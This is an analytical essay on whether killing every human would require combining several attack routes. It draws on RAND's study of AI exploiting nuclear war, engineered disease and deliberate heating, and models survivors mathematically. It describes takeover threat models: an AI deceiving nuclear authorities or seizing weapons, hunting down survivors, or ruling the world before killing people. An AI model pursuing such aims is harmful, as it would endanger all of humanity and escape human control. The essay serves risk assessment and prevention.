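# Whether killing every human would require combining several methods of attack

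## The argument that no single attack would reach everyone

One objection to the idea that an AI system, or people using one, could kill every human is that some people would survive any single method of attack. Some would be immune, some would live too far from everyone else, and some would have a place to hide. Killing them would take a second method, perhaps a third, and each added method would give the plan another way to fail.

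The objection bears on widely differing estimates of the risk from AI, several of which appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, and Elon Musk puts it at around 20 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, says 10 to 20 percent and adds that anyone who offers such a number is guessing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean that everybody dies. These estimates all concern future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

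Amodei's wording shows the first difficulty. People who seem to disagree about extinction are often talking about different events.

### Three thresholds

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a strict definition of extinction, under which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. The paper distinguishes extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over their future. Either of those could happen with many people still alive.

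The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts and people with strong forecasting records argue over global risks, used a looser threshold. As Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), it defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000. Because this definition allows for survivors, any probability given for the tournament's event is an upper limit on the probability that everyone dies by the same date. The tournament's figures don't show how much lower that probability is.

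The remaining threshold is the point at which too few people survive to continue the species. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation who led a study of AI and extinction, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. If he is right, humanity could recover from some events that the tournament would have scored as extinction.

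A headcount is also a crude measure, because four thousand people on one island are in a very different position from a thousand groups of four who never find one another. A group that cannot reproduce may still live for decades. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that inferring eventual extinction from a loss of reproductive viability requires further assumptions about biology, what technology remains and what anyone could do to help.

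A *route* is a way that people could die on a large scale, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or climate collapse. Its *reach*, r, is the share of people it would kill. Its *remainder* is the number of people it would leave alive, which is N × (1 − r) in a world of N people.

Vermeer gives the example of a hypothetical disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. With a little over 8 billion people alive, more than 800,000 would survive, about 160 times the tournament's threshold of 5,000. To get below that threshold, an attack would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive, and to meet the strict definition it would have to kill everyone.

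The disease that kills 99.99 percent of people would reduce the population by four factors of ten. Reducing the survivors to 5,000 would take a little over two more, and killing those 5,000 would take nearly four more. By this measure, an attack that seems almost total is less than halfway to killing everyone. The measure favours the sceptic's argument, though, and calls for some caution because it treats each tenfold cut as equally hard. Nobody knows whether that is true. The last few thousand people might be the hardest to find, or they might be dying anyway from lack of food.

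### The argument, premise by premise

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg classify extinction risks by how they start causing damage, how they grow to a global scale, and how they reach everyone. Prevention can stop a catastrophe at the start, response can stop it from spreading, and resilience can keep some people alive even when both have failed. The argument that no single attack would reach everyone is about the last stage. It assumes that prevention and response have failed, and concerns the people still alive after a global catastrophe.

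Vermeer's team at RAND began from roughly this position. Their hypothesis was that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have, and they then went looking for a counterexample. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Every single route leaves a remainder.
2. The remainder could carry on the species.
3. So extinction needs further routes, or follow-up actions, that reach the remainder.
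4. Each further requirement lowers the probability.

Therefore extinction is much less likely than a catastrophe that kills most people.

Premise 1, that every method of attack would leave survivors, is a bold generalisation because it covers methods nobody has thought of yet. History gives it some support, as Vermeer notes that past plagues were catastrophic and that human societies carried on. But the historical record could not contain a counterexample, because an event that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

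The premise also depends on how one counts routes. Two attacks of the same kind a year apart could count as one route or two. Counting more finely makes it easier to say that no single route reaches everyone, but it weakens the later claim that needing another route makes the attacker's task harder. An attacker who has succeeded once may be able to repeat the attack with little trouble, in which case requiring a second one adds little difficulty.

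The argument needs premise 2, that the remainder could carry on the species, because extinction can still follow when an attack leaves survivors. Suppose a route leaves 300 people, too old or too scattered to have children who live. They will eventually die of ordinary causes, and the species will go extinct without any further attack. The sceptic therefore has to claim not only that some people would survive the first attack, but that enough would survive, near enough to one another, in a world that can still feed them.

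Step 3 follows from those two premises. Sienicki and Sienicki reach the same conclusion from the strict definition, since a process able to devastate the world's institutions would still need an additional mechanism to eliminate the people who remained. They also caution that extinction could occur without a separate stage in which civilisation collapses first. The additional mechanisms therefore need not follow one another and could all begin on the same day.

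A *follow-up action* is anything an attacker does after a first attack to reach its survivors. Vermeer points out that an AI would have to keep operating without human support at this stage, since the society that had kept it running would be collapsing. The ability to take follow-up action also distinguishes AI from hazards such as volcanoes, which cannot pursue survivors. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave AI the highest extinction risk of the dangers they considered, and in *The Extinction Tournament* Alexander tentatively suggests that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt survivors down.

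Premise 4, that each further requirement lowers the probability of success, is nearly a truism, because an attack that must do two things cannot be likelier to succeed than an attack that must do only one of them. But the probability may fall by a factor of a thousand or hardly at all. It hardly falls if whatever lets an attacker meet the first requirement also lets it meet the second.

For the same reason the conclusion contains a good deal more than the premises hand over. Everyone dying is a special case of most people dying, so the first can never be more probable than the second. No premise about immunity or bunkers is necessary to establish that. What the sceptic wants is the word "much", and a small formula shows where it has to come from:

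P(everyone dies) = P(most people die) × P(everyone dies, given that most people die)

This is the ordinary multiplication rule. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability of what follows it, and they note that this assumes nothing about independence. The whole dispute is about the last factor, the chance that such a catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills most people is 10 percent. If one in a hundred such catastrophes goes on to kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent and the sceptic is right. If half of them do, the chance is 5 percent, and "much less likely" is no longer a fair description.

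### Who would be left

The premises imply that any single attack would leave some survivors, but not who they would be. This matters because people would survive for at least three different reasons, and each reason would stop holding under different conditions.

Immunity is a property of a person's body, and the clearest example is someone who catches a disease that kills nearly everyone else and recovers. Vermeer's figure of 800,000 survivors is the closest this literature comes to counting such people. He based it on lethality alone, which assumes that the disease reaches everyone, so anyone who was never exposed would be an additional survivor.

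Immune survivors would also be thinly spread. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors and a village of 500 would most likely have none, though survivors would cluster if resistance ran in families. This counts against premise 2, because scattered survivors would have to find one another before they could carry on anything. Resistance to one agent also would not protect them against another, or against fire or hunger.

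Even the worst pandemic might miss people in isolated places, such as Alexander's examples of remote islands and an uncontacted Amazonian tribe. Other communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was coming, and Vermeer treats this as the key limitation on a pandemic as a means of extinction. Isolation protects people from threats that have to travel to reach them, especially those that travel with other people. But soot or volcanic haze that dims the sun can still cut harvests on an island that no stranger has visited in years.

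*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), the best recent survey of how far location helps, draws on 152 documents about pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, large eruptions and several ways of losing the electricity grid. It finds no place on Earth that is resilient against all of these catastrophes. Geographic isolation was among the factors that came up most often. Australia did best across the range of scenarios, but it would still depend on continued trade and cooperation with other countries, which an isolated country gives up.

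The review by Jehn and colleagues supports the point that a place safe from one route may be exposed to another, but it does not refute premise 1. Jehn and colleagues assess whether a society can keep its critical functions going and its people in tolerable welfare, and a country could fail that test with millions of survivors.

Shelter protects people only for as long as their supplies last. People in a bunker can survive a blast, and with enough food they might outlast the cold and dark that could follow a nuclear war. Three years of supplies would be enough if the danger passed in two years, but not if it lasted thirty, unless the people inside could find some way to live with it when they came out. They also have to be inside at the right moment, so shelter favours those who had warning or happened to be underground already. But shelter protects against a wider range of dangers than immunity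 does, because a closed door and filtered air help against several at once.

A person may have more than one of these protections. For example, a family may live on a remote island and have a well-stocked cellar.

### Where the replies aim

Few critics quarrel with the logic of step 3. If there are survivors who could rebuild, something has to reach them.

Some critics reject premise 1 because they think at least one route could leave no survivors, by destroying conditions that every human needs to live. Vermeer's team tested the hypothesis that no such route exists, and came to accept that one might. One worry about premise 2 is that survivors of such a large disaster would be too scattered, or too vulnerable to further misfortune, to last.

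The most common reply disputes the step from premise 4 to the conclusion, not either of those premises. An attacker able to carry out one route would presumably notice whom it missed, and could plan several routes together from the start so that each reached people the others missed. The RAND report itself acknowledges that a capable adversary might "employ multiple methods together", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). On this view, the requirements are parts of one plan, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a result.

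Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* rejects the assumption that extinction would come through an attack. In its scenario, an AI first takes control of the world, and any killing happens afterwards, with no deadline. Any survivors would then live under the rule of the AI that meant to kill them, and follow-up actions could take as many years as necessary.

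## Whether any single route could reach everyone

The May 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, comes closest to directly testing premise 1, that any single route would leave some survivors. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American* that they doubted forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers, so they worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone instead of estimating probabilities. They did not study whether an AI would ever try.

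The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. One working scenario would refute this, but no number of failed ones would prove it, because the next might work. The team examined how an AI might exploit three dangers commonly called existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change). They counted a scenario as successful only if it killed everyone, even if it caused society to collapse.

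The hypothesis is about AI, though, while premise 1 is about routes. A scenario supports premise 1 if it fails because it would leave survivors, but not if it fails because no AI could obtain the means, since someone else might still kill everyone with them.

Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three fields, and that the team was in effect trying to predict the choices of something much cleverer than themselves. This is a good objection to reading the study as proof that AI could not kill everyone. It does not weaken a counterexample, because a working scenario refutes the hypothesis however few cases the team looked at. A commenter on the Observatory's post thought the critics should at least name a method that RAND had missed. That is a fair request from a sceptic who claims only that no known method could reach everyone,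 but premise 1 is a stronger claim.

### RAND's three verdicts

Vermeer expects that some people would survive a nuclear war even if an AI somehow launched every warhead owned by the nine nuclear-armed countries. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all of the world's farmland. Even with the worst choice of targets, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

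The RAND team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to the report as quoted by The Sociable. That sentence does not separate the difficulty of getting the weapons used from the difficulty of killing everyone with them. RAND seems to have considered the first a smaller obstacle. According to Existential Risk Observatory, the report rates as serious risks both that an AI could deceive the people with authority over nuclear weapons into attacking and that it could take control of the weapons itself. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the difficulty of killing everyone, and specifically on the finding that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". This finding supports premise 1 as likely rather than certain.

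Vermeer's team was less certain about disease. It could not determine whether a deliberate pandemic was a likely extinction risk and wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility". The team thought that several diseases together could probably kill close to 100 percent of the people they infected. The obstacle was infecting everyone, because communities would cut themselves off.

Suppose a disease kills 99.99 percent of the people it infects, and infects all but one person in a thousand. In a world of 8 billion, about 800,000 people catch it and live, and 8 million never catch it. Making the disease deadlier could kill at most the 800,000. The other 8 million would survive, and by then they would know about the disease and have strong reason to avoid strangers.

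RAND accordingly held that disease alone would leave some people alive, and that an AI would need follow-up actions to reach the isolated groups. The team could not rule out disease followed by a successful search for the people it had missed. Premise 1 allows for that combination, so RAND's verdict is more compatible with the premise than it sounds.

Heating the planet is the method that casts doubt on premise 1. Vermeer does not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people would move to wherever they could still live, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He concludes that deliberately releasing enough of them could leave no place on Earth where people could live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential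 falsification of our hypothesis".

RAND included the word "potential" because it was unclear what an AI would contribute to such a scheme, which would involve years of hiding large-scale manufacturing from international monitors. That doubt helps defend a hypothesis about AI, but not premise 1, which says that every route leaves survivors whoever uses it. By RAND's own account, then, premise 1 is false for at least one route. The Observatory overlooks this when it says in its reply that RAND found extinction highly unlikely in all three cases, although RAND's finding on heating is the study's strongest evidence for the Observatory's position.

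Vermeer's general requirement of follow-up actions is hard to reconcile with heating that makes the planet uninhabitable, since the heat would kill any remaining people without anyone having to find them. He may mean that someone would have to keep the factories running as the workforce died, or he may allow that some people would survive for a while in cooled, sealed shelters. A sceptic could use those shelters to defend premise 1, but the shelters would have to be self-sufficient for centuries, and nobody has run a sealed settlement for anything like that long.

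The heating scenario comes from a single modelling exercise and extrapolates far outside any climate humans have known. RAND presents it as a possible refutation. It is reasonable to think premise 1 is probably false for this route, and to wait for other groups to check the physics.

### Finding people and removing what they live on

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to think about why heating would succeed where thousands of warheads fail. For the last of their three stages, the "endgame", they sort extinction risks into five classes. Some kill everyone directly, and others do so indirectly, by taking away something people need to survive in the long run.

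| Class | How it ends the species | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity (direct) | It is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be | A deadly gamma-ray burst that strikes the entire planet |
| Vector (direct) | People carry it with them, so it goes where they go | A sufficiently deadly pandemic |
| Agency (direct) | A human or machine deliberately tries to reach everyone | An AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its aims |
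| Habitat (indirect) | The environment can no longer easily support human life | A long winter after an asteroid strike |
| Capability (indirect) | Society permanently loses an ability that it needs | A collapse after nuclear war from which nobody recovers |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside the possibility of a catastrophe reaching everyone by luck. Without luck, a direct risk can reach everyone only if it is already everywhere, travels with people, or has someone directing it.

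Premise 1 is most convincing for vector risks. A disease has to get to each person, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that this includes submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a disaster shelter. Each group is a separate obstacle. If there are a thousand sealed shelters, the disease has to get into all of them, and building another thousand doubles the number of places where it can fail.

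Having many hiding places helps against a disease, but survival after the loss of the habitat depends on the best-supplied group and on whether any spot on Earth stays liveable. Suppose that the same thousand shelters hold enough food for five years, and that nobody can grow anything outside for eight. Everyone in them would starve, as would everyone in a second thousand shelters with the same supplies, but people in a single shelter with nine years of food could survive.

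A habitat risk can leave survivors if it is too mild or ends too soon. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class nuclear winter as a habitat risk because of how it would cause extinction if it did, which is compatible with RAND's doubt that it would be severe enough to kill everyone. The dark and cold would pass after some years, and some people would have enough food to last until then. The gases in the heating scenario would outlast any store of food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not discuss deliberate heating, but it fits their habitat class. If the heat became bad enough to kill people outdoors wherever they went, it would start to become a ubiquity risk.

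So premise 1 should be narrower. Any route that has to reach each person would plausibly miss some. There is much less reason to think that people would survive a route that makes the whole Earth uninhabitable for a long time.

This does not yet tell anyone how likely extinction is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as a product of three stages:

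p = c × g × e

The factor c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe causes human extinction. The formula is the previous section's two-factor rule with the first factor, the probability of a global catastrophe, split into c × g. Together, premises 1 and 2 are an argument that e is small.

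For a route that destroys the habitat, c, the chance of causing a global catastrophe, could be tiny while e, the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone, is close to 1. Suppose route A has a one in ten chance of causing a global catastrophe, but only one in a thousand of those catastrophes kills everyone. Route B has a one in a thousand chance of causing a global catastrophe, which then kills everyone nine times in ten. The chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 from route A and 9 in 10,000 from route B. Route B therefore accounts for nine tenths of the combined extinction risk, even though route A is a hundred times more likely to cause a global catastrophe and is the one most people would worry about.

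That is why a single exception to premise 1 matters. A sceptic can concede the exception and reply that deliberate heating would be extremely hard to organise in secret, which may well be true. Vermeer calls all of his team's extinction scenarios immensely challenging to carry out. But the sceptic is then relying on c, the chance that anyone ever manages it, and no longer on some people being immune, isolated or sheltered.

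The formula also helps in choosing protections, because halving any one of its three factors halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against spending effort on a factor that is close to 1 and hard to change. Remote islands and well-stocked bunkers can reduce e for a pandemic. If heating would kill everyone, islands and bunkers would do almost nothing against it, and monitoring what factories produce would be much more useful. Vermeer recommends restrictions on the gases.

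### How far the known threats fall short

RAND looked at three cases. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the academic literature on many more, from lava flows to particle physics experiments. Its general finding, which is close to premise 1, is that many of these threats could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to wipe out the species on their own.

Natural threats have left a geological record. Scientists once thought that the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence suggests that it did not. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could wipe out humanity. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, would threaten extinction, although some scholars think that some human populations would survive.

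This last disagreement matters for Vermeer's comparison between nuclear war and the dinosaurs' meteor. If some people would survive such an impact, some would presumably survive a nuclear war that produced less ash. But if nobody would survive the impact, a smaller amount of ash might also kill everyone. Humans, unlike dinosaurs, can store food, which favours Vermeer, but the comparison alone cannot show how much ash humans could survive.

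Premise 1 has a clear exception in the long run. The sun is slowly growing brighter, and within several billion years it will make the Earth uninhabitable to animals. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that by then people may have adapted or spread beyond the planet. The plausibility of premise 1 therefore depends on the limits of particular threats over particular lengths of time.

No recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the Indigenous population there. That was a tenfold reduction in one part of the world, and extinction would take nearly ten successive tenfold reductions worldwide. Estimates for nuclear war come only from models, and they differ. One group of scientists estimated that a war between the United States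 and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly by famine, which would leave about 3 billion alive. Another group expects much less soot and a milder outcome.

ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path from a natural pandemic to human extinction. Experts disagree more about engineered diseases. He cites one pair of researchers who call the likelihood of full extinction from them "extremely low" without ruling it out, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Other scholars have criticised Ord's figure as too high. Disagreement this wide among informed people usually means there is very little data, and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledges that these estimates are largely subjective.

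He reports that Ord and another philosopher, William MacAskill, think the direct risk of extinction from ordinary climate change is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have barely explored the worst cases.

The review and the RAND study therefore agree about nuclear war and mostly agree about ordinary warming, and neither settles whether engineered disease could kill everyone. RAND goes further by considering what someone could do to heat the planet on purpose. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews warming as a by-product of what people already do, which has natural limits because people notice the harm and some of them change course. A list of familiar hazards is a fair guide to accidents but a poorer guide to what a determined attacker might find.

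ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that technologies nobody has developed yet pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. His survey shows that most known threats would leave survivors, but it doesn't cover those future technologies, which weakens any inference from it to premise 1 in its general form. He is also cautious about combinations, calling total extinction "a very high bar" even for several of the known threats together.

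### Whether the survivors could carry on

Premise 2 says that the people whom a route misses could continue the species. How plausible this is depends on how many people are missed. It would be very hard to deny after a nuclear war that left 3 billion people alive, but it is much less clear for a route that killed 99.9999 percent of people, because about 8,000 would remain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this percentage in a note. They say that such a catastrophe is strictly only an indirect extinction risk, because it would still have to stop the survivors from recovering. But it also resembles a direct risk, because anything that reached so nearly everyone must have some way of getting to almost anybody.

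The survivors could slowly dwindle instead of recovering. If each generation of Vermeer's 800,000 survivors were only 90 percent as large as the one before, the population would disappear after about 130 generations, or more than 3,000 years. If each generation were half as large, it would take about 20 generations, or 500 years. Real populations would probably die out sooner, because the last few hundred people would have trouble finding one another. Still, whatever held down births would have to last for centuries. A ruined climate might last that long, but a shortage of doctors probably would not hold down births enough, since people had children for most of history without doctors.

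A second disaster could also kill the survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. RAND makes the point more strongly in a report quoted by The Sociable, writing that there could be a high risk of extinction "even with a viable surviving human population", because a smaller and poorer humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

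Some evidence counts against this worry. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of driving humanity extinct in any given year, a figure ÓhÉigeartaigh includes in his review. At that rate, 10,000 years of weakness would add little more than 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. People had no industry and almost no medicine for nearly all of the period behind the estimate, so losing modern technology does not seem fatal by itself.

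The estimate may not apply well to the survivors of an attack. It describes populations that were spread over large areas for much of their history and had the skills to live where they were. Eight thousand people in one valley could all die in one flood or one bad winter, and people who have always bought their food might not know how to grow it. The planet might also be in worse condition. Seth Baum, another researcher on global risks, has made the related objection that the estimate leaves out how natural hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

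Premise 2 therefore looks solid when a route would leave millions of survivors or more across several continents, which is also when premise 1 is easiest to defend. Premise 2 becomes doubtful as a route comes closer to killing everyone. If a disease could leave only a few thousand scattered survivors, for example, premise 1 would still hold but premise 2 might not.

### What counts as one route

RAND's disease case shows most clearly how premise 1 depends on the way routes are counted. The study treats disease as one threat, but the near-total lethality that Vermeer describes comes from a combination of diseases. If each disease is a separate route, premise 1 may be true of every one, since each would spare the people who happened to resist it. If disease in general is one route, resistance protects hardly anyone, and almost all the survivors would be isolated people. Counting diseases together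 therefore weakens premise 1, even though the evidence about each disease is the same.

Routes can be counted so narrowly or so broadly that the result is absurd. If every warhead is a separate route, premise 1 is true of nuclear war but uninformative, since nobody believes that a single warhead could kill everyone. At the other extreme, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list an AI that kills humanity as one risk, in the agency class, whatever methods it uses. If one attacker's entire campaign is a single route, a successful campaign leaves no survivors by definition, and premise 1 amounts to denying that any campaign could succeed.

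Repeated use of one weapon is harder to classify. RAND's finding concerns "a single nuclear winter", which leaves open what a second one would do to people who had just used up their stores. But Vermeer's scenario already launches every existing warhead, so a second nuclear war would require someone to build a new arsenal amid the destruction left by the first, which would be a new task.

Two attacks should count as separate routes if the second could fail for a substantial reason that would not have stopped the first. Several diseases that one attacker develops with the same skills and equipment would then be largely one route. A second nuclear war would be a separate route, because the attacker would have to rearm. A search for isolated communities after a pandemic would also be separate, because an attacker able to infect cities might still be unable to find people in hiding.

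By this rule, premise 1 holds for disease because some people are isolated, holds for nuclear war on present evidence, and probably fails for deliberate heating. The factor e in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. It avoids the problem of counting routes because it stays the same however many are counted.

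## How survivors are counted when routes overlap

According to premise 3, an attacker needs further routes or follow-up actions to reach anyone who survives the first route. How many it would need depends on who the survivors are and whether what saved them from the first route would also save them from the next.

A route's *miss rate*, m, is the share of people it leaves alive, which is 1 − r for a route with reach r. Suppose that routes A, B and C all act on a population of N people, and that surviving one of them has no bearing on surviving another. Then:

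expected survivors = N × m(A) × m(B) × m(C)

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same rule to whole civilisations facing several independent threats. If 8.2 billion people face three routes that each miss one person in 1,000, route A leaves 8.2 million alive, route B leaves 8,200 of those, and route C leaves about 8.

Nobody has measured the miss rate of any such route. The figure of one in 1,000 and the other rates given for A, B and C are only illustrations.

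If B and C miss the same people as A, 8.2 million people survive all three attacks, and B and C add no deaths. At the other extreme, if B reaches everyone A missed, nobody survives. The same three miss rates could therefore result in 8.2 million survivors, 8, or none.

*Overlap* is the degree to which two routes miss the same people. It matters for any disaster with several causes. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* reports that Luke Kemp, a researcher on global risks, expects that if humanity does end, a combination of disasters is far more likely to be the cause than any single event. But a second disaster adds to the death toll only by killing people who survived the first.

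The multiplication can be repaired so that it holds at any degree of overlap:

survivors = N × m(A) × (share of A's survivors whom B misses) × (share of the remaining survivors whom C misses)

When misses are independent, both of those shares are one in 1,000. When the overlap is complete, both are 1.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that one generally cannot multiply together the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, or directly combine estimates that start from different events. An estimate of B's miss rate in today's world has the same problem, because B would act on the world that A left behind. A's survivors might be hungry and short of medicine, which would lower B's miss rate, or they might have shut themselves away, which would raise it.

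### Why an average miss rate misleads

Suppose 820,000 people, one in 10,000 of the world's population, have some protection that works against all three routes. Each route misses half of them. Each route still misses one person in 1,000 across the whole population, so it misses slightly fewer than one in 1,000 of everyone else. Within each group, misses are independent.

| | Protected group | Everyone else | Total alive | Share whom the latest route missed |
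|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 820,000 | 8,199,180,000 | 8,200,000,000 | |
| After A | 410,000 | 7,790,000 | 8,200,000 | 0.1% |
| After A and B | 205,000 | 7,400 | 212,400 | 2.6% |
| After A, B and C | 102,500 | 7 | 102,507 | 48% |

About 102,500 people survive instead of 8, although the average miss rates have not changed. Route C is as deadly as route A for any given person, but it misses nearly half of the people it acts on because nearly everyone still alive belongs to the protected group.

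The general formula adds up the survivors of every group:

expected survivors = sum over groups of (group size × the group's miss rate for A × its miss rate for B × its miss rate for C)

Each route multiplies every group by its own miss rate, so the best-protected group's advantage compounds and it comes to make up most of this sum. In the example, other people outnumber the protected group by 10,000 to 1 at the start and by 19 to 1 after the first route. After the second, the protected group outnumbers them by about 28 to 1. It would take twenty such routes to bring the expected number of survivors in the group below one. If misses were independent across the whole population, four routes would be enough.

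A group can make up most of the survivors in this way only if it is protected against every route. If route C missed only one in 1,000 of the protected group, 205 members would survive instead of 102,500. A sceptic who points to a very safe community therefore has to show that it is safe from the whole combination.

Software engineers have studied a close relative of this problem for decades. They sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, hoping that when one version fails on some input another will get it right. An input on which every version fails corresponds to a person whom every route misses. As Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, explain, such failures tend to coincide because different teams find the same inputs difficult. A model by Littlewood and Miller expresses this as a covariance,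 which measures how far two rates rise and fall together. For two routes it becomes:

share whom both miss = m(A) × m(B) + covariance of the two miss rates across people

In the example, 212,400 people survive both A and B. The product of the average miss rates accounts for only 8,200 of them, and the covariance accounts for the rest.

The covariance can also be negative, if people who are hard to reach by one route are easy to reach by the other. Fewer people then survive than if the routes were independent. Almeida and colleagues note that software can show the same pattern when teams must use different methods, although even ordinary independence is probably unlikely.

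*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect in programs written by AI systems. The researchers ran 48 versions of a missile-defence program on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Taking the majority verdict of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Overlap between routes could similarly make a second attack much less effective than its miss rate suggests, but not useless.

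### The chance that nobody survives

The expected number of survivors is an average over all possible outcomes, so it does not directly give the chance that everyone dies. In the independent case, each of 8.2 billion people has a one in a billion chance of surviving all three routes. The actual number of survivors could be 5 or 12, and very occasionally it would be zero.

The Poisson distribution describes how many successes to expect when there are a great many separate chances and each is tiny. Under it, the chance of no successes depends only on the expected number:

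P(nobody survives) = e^(−expected survivors)

Each additional expected survivor multiplies the chance that nobody survives by about 0.37. That chance is 37 percent with one expected survivor, 14 percent with two, and about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,600, with 8.2. Eight people scattered around the world would have little hope of continuing the species, but humanity would not yet be extinct under the strict definition.

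But people usually survive or die in groups, such as a family sharing a cellar or a crew sharing a ship. If each group has 50 people, the 8.2 expected survivors are equivalent to 0.164 expected surviving groups, and the chance that no group survives is e^(−0.164), or about 85 percent. The average is still 8.2 survivors, but it now comes from an 85 percent chance that nobody survives and a 15 percent chance that at least 50 people do.

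Even the 102,500 expected survivors in the earlier example are compatible with a high chance of extinction. The 820,000 protected people might live in 820 communities of 1,000, each with an independent one in eight chance of escaping all three routes. The chance that every community dies is then far too small to matter. If they live in ten communities of 82,000, it is about 26 percent. If they form a single community that survives or dies as one, it is 87.5 percent. (These figures leave out the seven or so expected survivors from the rest of the population.)

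In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez supposes that 800,000 people survive a catastrophe and that each group of them has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 1,000, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000, it is 45 percent. She considers 99 percent too pessimistic for a group of 10,000 and would go no higher than 90 percent, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

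Her calculation covers hunger, disease and natural disasters in the following decades, and assumes that the groups' fates are independent. She thinks this assumption is fairly safe for survivors who are few and far apart, because a drought in one valley doesn't affect people on another continent. She acknowledges that any correlation between the groups would make extinction more likely than her figures suggest. Correlation is a larger worry if someone is still attacking, because a deliberate attack can strike many groups for the same reason.

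Giving every group the same 99 percent chance of dying out, whatever its size, is also unrealistic. *Colonization and Collapse* (2015) analyses a mathematical model of colonies in which each individual has a fixed chance of surviving a catastrophe. In the model, a small colony is more likely than a large one to lose everyone, and a population with many colonies suffers more catastrophes in total, but many small colonies are still a better survival strategy than one big colony. This advantage depends on catastrophes striking the colonies separately. If one catastrophe struck them all, and each individual had the same chance of surviving as before, dividing the population would not change the chance that it killed everyone.

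### Which protections work against more than one route

Routes overlap because some protections, such as remoteness, work against more than one of them. The distance between remote communities also matters. *Catastrophe Management and Inter-Reserve Distance for Marine Reserve Networks* models two marine reserves and assumes that a catastrophe that strikes at least one of them strikes both with probability e^(−d/μ), where d is the distance between them and μ is the average size of a catastrophe. Reserves one average catastrophe apart share 37 percent of their disasters, and reserves three apart share 5 percent. By the same reasoning, a series of regional disasters would affect two islands 1,000 kilometres apart fairly independently, but a worldwide winter would affect both.

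Stored food also protects people in more than one way. It keeps them alive when harvests fail, and it lets them avoid strangers while a disease spreads. But food eaten during one disaster is not there for the next. Three years of supplies could feed a household through a famine and an epidemic that came together, but could be gone if the epidemic came four years after the famine began. The overlap between two routes can therefore be larger when they coincide than when one follows the other.

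People in closed living quarters, such as submarines and polar stations, would also have high miss rates for several routes, which raises the expected number of survivors. But people in the same quarters share air, food and machinery, so they would tend to live or die together. For any given expected number of survivors, this raises the chance that no one survives.

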